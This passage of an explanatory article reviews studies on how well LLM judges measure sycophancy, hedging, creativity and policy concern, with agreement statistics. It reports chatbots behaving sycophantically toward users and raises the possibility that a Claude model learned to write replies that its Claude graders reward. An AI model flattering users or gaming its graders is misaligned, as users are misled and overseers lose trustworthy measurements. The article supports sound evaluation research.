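| GPT-5 | 502 of 6,421 | 56.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2,312 of 6,414 | 25.3% | 9.1% |

GPT-5 looks more than twice as sycophantic as Gemini on the main measure but about half as sycophantic in the last column. The ranking of the models is therefore less robust than the central finding, that models endorse users' actions more than people do. Cheng and colleagues checked that this finding holds for almost all the models however the labels are combined.

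### Flattery and agreement in 10,019 conversations

A judge can also rate one part of sycophancy better than another. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,510 Americans talk with chatbots about economic decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger. Some of the chatbots had instructions to be more sycophantic. Claude Sonnet 4 rated all 10,019 conversations from 1 to 9 for flattery and for agreement with the user, with 5 as neutral. Research assistants rated 160 of the conversations, with two people rating each one.

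| | Flattery | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between Claude and a person | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Correlation between two people | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary chatbot, average rating by people | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Ordinary chatbot, average rating by Claude | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Increase for the more sycophantic chatbot, rated by people | 0.69 | 1.16 |
| Increase for the more sycophantic chatbot, rated by Claude | 0.63 | 0.68 |

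Claude's ratings of flattery correlated better with people's ratings than people's ratings did with each other. This can happen because random errors in both people's ratings lower the correlation between them, while Claude's ratings may contain less random error. If people's errors are random, a perfect measure would correlate with one person's ratings at only √0.223, or 0.47, so Claude was close to the maximum. For agreement, which is closer to what most AI researchers mean by sycophancy, the maximum is √0.424, or 0.65, and Claude's correlation was 0.30, less than half of that. With only 160 conversations, though, the gap between Claude's 0.30 and the 0.42 between people could be due to chance.

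Claude also gave higher ratings than people. On agreement, people rated the ordinary chatbot 0.8 points above neutral, while Claude rated it 2.5 points above. People and Claude both rated the more sycophantic chatbot as more agreeable, so Claude's ratings are good evidence of which chatbot was more sycophantic but poor evidence of how sycophantic either was.

For their main measure, Conlon and Schwardmann gave Claude a narrower task. It went through a list of arguments for and against the user's initial choice and marked which ones the chatbot had mentioned. Claude matched a person's answer 79% of the time, and two people matched each other 73% of the time.

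### Anthropic's sycophancy figures

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an LLM judge to estimate how often Claude was sycophantic. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded these for sycophancy, which gave an estimate of 9% overall and higher rates in conversations about relationships and spirituality.

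To reduce errors, Anthropic revised the grader's instructions and checked a small subset of its decisions by hand. For privacy reasons, the checkers used conversations that users had submitted as feedback, which may differ from ordinary ones. Anthropic did not say in the post how many decisions the checkers reviewed or how often they agreed with the grader.

The 9% is hard to interpret without the grader's error rates. Suppose the grader catches 80% of sycophantic conversations. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the others, Rogan and Gladen's correction gives a true rate of 9%. If it wrongly flags 7%, the true rate is below 3%. Some of the differences between topics could also arise because the grader's error rates vary by topic. For example, the grader might classify respect for someone's spiritual beliefs as a failure to push back.

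Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations about relationships, with a copy of Claude grading the replies. In tests on real conversations where earlier versions had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. The improvement may well be real, but Claude models graded both the replies in training and the conversations in the study, so the new model may partly have learned to write replies that Claude graders score well.

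### Blind spots that judges share

An LLM judge may miss a fault because its own writing has the same fault. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), people and a language model rated 100 short stories by human writers and 100 by AI, without being told who had written them. People gave the two groups similar scores for creativity, 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI ones. The model gave the human stories 4.90 and every AI story a 5.

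Scores like these can't show which AI model writes the most creative stories. The judge was not much better at ranking the human stories. Its rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The highest correlation among the 11 qualities was 0.31, for elaboration, which has more to do with length and detail than with creativity. How much of this is due to the judge depends on how well the human readers agreed, because no measure can closely match ratings that are mostly personal taste.

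Some researchers use several judges to limit such biases. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, two models label each case and a third, from another developer, decides when they disagree, which happened in about a fifth of cases.

Using two judges doesn't help when both make the same mistake. In a test of AI tutors reported in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two judges disagreed about 530 replies. The researchers read them all and labelled 520 as sycophantic, so the stricter judge was right about 98% of the disputed replies. They also read 100 randomly chosen replies on which the judges had agreed, and found 10 that were sycophantic but that both judges had passed. An evaluator who read only the disputed replies would have missed these errors.

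### Judges that react to hedges and length

The surface words that a lexicon counts can also sway LLM judges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing whether they were correct. Five models then compared the answers with a reference. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were unaltered but only 47.8% with the added phrases. For the larger Llama 3 70B, the share fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. People judged the answers on correctness and did not mark down the hedged ones.

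The effect was smaller in larger models, but Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Style over Substance?* that newer models still show it, at least when reviewing scientific papers. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to an AI conference, making one version sound more confident and another less confident while keeping the findings and evidence the same. The confident versions contained 0.8 hedges per 1,000 words and the cautious ones 13.6. Six newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed the versions separately and consistently favoured confident writing.

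The rewriting may have changed the papers' claims slightly. An automatic check scored the cautious versions 0.895 out of 1 for factual consistency with the originals, and the confident ones 0.965. Removing the hedging and boosting words raised the cautious versions' score to 0.935, so the hedges explain much of the gap but perhaps not all of it. A reviewer could also reasonably give less credit to a paper whose authors seem unsure of their results. Still, an evaluator who asks a judge to rate the quality of hedged and unhedged answers may unknowingly be measuring hedging as well as quality.

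Answer length also skews both word counts and judges' ratings, but the direction of the error in the ratings depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports tests on answers padded with nothing useful. Three models preferred the padded answers, Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. Replacing one judge with another could therefore reverse a comparison between a chatbot that gives long answers and one that gives short answers. An evaluator can divide a word count by length, but there is no equally simple correction for a judge.

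### Consistent ratings of the wrong thing

Like word counts, judges can be highly consistent without measuring what they are meant to measure. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) used responses to a European Commission consultation on regulating AI from 348 companies, public bodies, citizens and others who had both answered a survey and submitted a text. A language model, Qwen 3.5, rated each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights and support for making AI decisions explainable.

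Over five runs, the ratings were almost identical, with intraclass correlations of 0.994 to 0.996, where 1 means perfect consistency. But they barely correlated with the same respondents' survey answers, at 0.029 for safety, 0.097 for explainability and 0.176 for rights. The model's rights rating also correlated almost as well with the survey question on explainability (0.162) as with the one on rights, which suggests that the rating was measuring a general tone of concern.

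Some of the mismatch arises because the prompt asked whether the text talked about safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the respondent was about them. Almost everyone who mentions safety risks in such a document is concerned to some degree, so the rating could not distinguish mild from strong concern. A human coder given the same instructions might have done no better.

The concern organisations expressed also depended on the setting. Compared with their survey answers, business associations expressed much more concern in their public texts than other respondents did, and public authorities expressed less. The ratings are therefore poor evidence of how worried organisations are, though they may be useful evidence of what organisations choose to emphasise in public.

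A judge's errors can also depend on whose words it is reading. Pita describes a study by Ashwin and colleagues, who had four language models label 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For 10 of the 19 labels, the models' errors were related to characteristics of the speaker, such as being a refugee or having a son. For low educational ambition, the errors were large enough to reverse the label's relationship with such characteristics. A classifier trained on the sociologists' own labels had this problem with only one label, so the newer, more general method was worse here.

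Pita's proposed remedy is to break a construct into yes-or-no questions, make the model quote the words that support each answer, and combine the answers by a published rule. For sycophancy, the questions might be whether the user stated something false, whether the reply corrected it, and whether the reply praised the user. In the antibiotics example, Reply A would get credit for its correction despite saying "Great question!", and a sceptic could check each step. Pita has not yet published a full demonstration, and warns that a visible chain of reasoning can still be the wrong one.

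### What a fair comparison requires

The first requirement for comparing methods is to run them all on the same texts. In *PersistBench* (2026), a judge of sycophancy had a kappa of 0.54 with human labels on 50 replies. The phrase list in the toxin study had the same kappa for refusals, but this doesn't show that the judge was no better than a phrase list, because sycophancy is harder to label than refusal. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared their measures of excessive praise on the same replies, so they could show that a general judge did worse than adding up the praise that a language model had detected.

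All the methods also need the same human labels, from people who haven't seen any method's answers. At least two people should label the items independently, since their agreement shows how much to expect of any measure. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), the categories that were hardest for the judges were also the hardest for people, whose kappas with each other were only 0.33 and 0.44. A judge with a kappa of 0.40 in such a category may be doing as well as a person. By contrast, when Feng and colleagues sorted errors in models' reasoning, people agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.83 and with the judge at 0.73, so the judge still had room to improve. The check in *Prompt Optimization* used only 15 items per category, and even 12 matches out of 15 would be compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 55% to 93%.

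A judge looks better than it is when its agreement with the majority of several people is compared with those people's agreement with one another. Suppose three coders and a judge each label 85% of replies correctly, half the replies are sycophantic, and their errors are independent. Any two coders will have a kappa of 0.49, but the judge will have a kappa of 0.61 with the coders' majority, because the majority is right more often than any one coder. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports a similar gap, with a kappa of 0.63 between pairs of annotators and 0.70 between the judge and their majority, so its result doesn't show that the judge was better than a typical annotator.

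Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing GPT-4o with each student separately. Another solution is to also score each person against the others. In *FIGS*, individual annotators scored between 0.57 and 0.71 on a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Two judges scored 0.75 and 0.82 on the same conversations, above every annotator, but only 0.63 to 0.68 on a separate test set. The judges also agreed less with people about which rules a reply had broken. On the test set, the rules cited by judges and people overlapped by 35% to 59% on average, depending on the judge and the method of calculation.

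To compare chatbots, the evaluator also needs each method's error rates for each chatbot. Nearly all the judge's errors in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* involved marking answers incorrect that people considered correct. It did so about equally often in every experimental condition, so the errors largely cancelled out when the researchers compared conditions.
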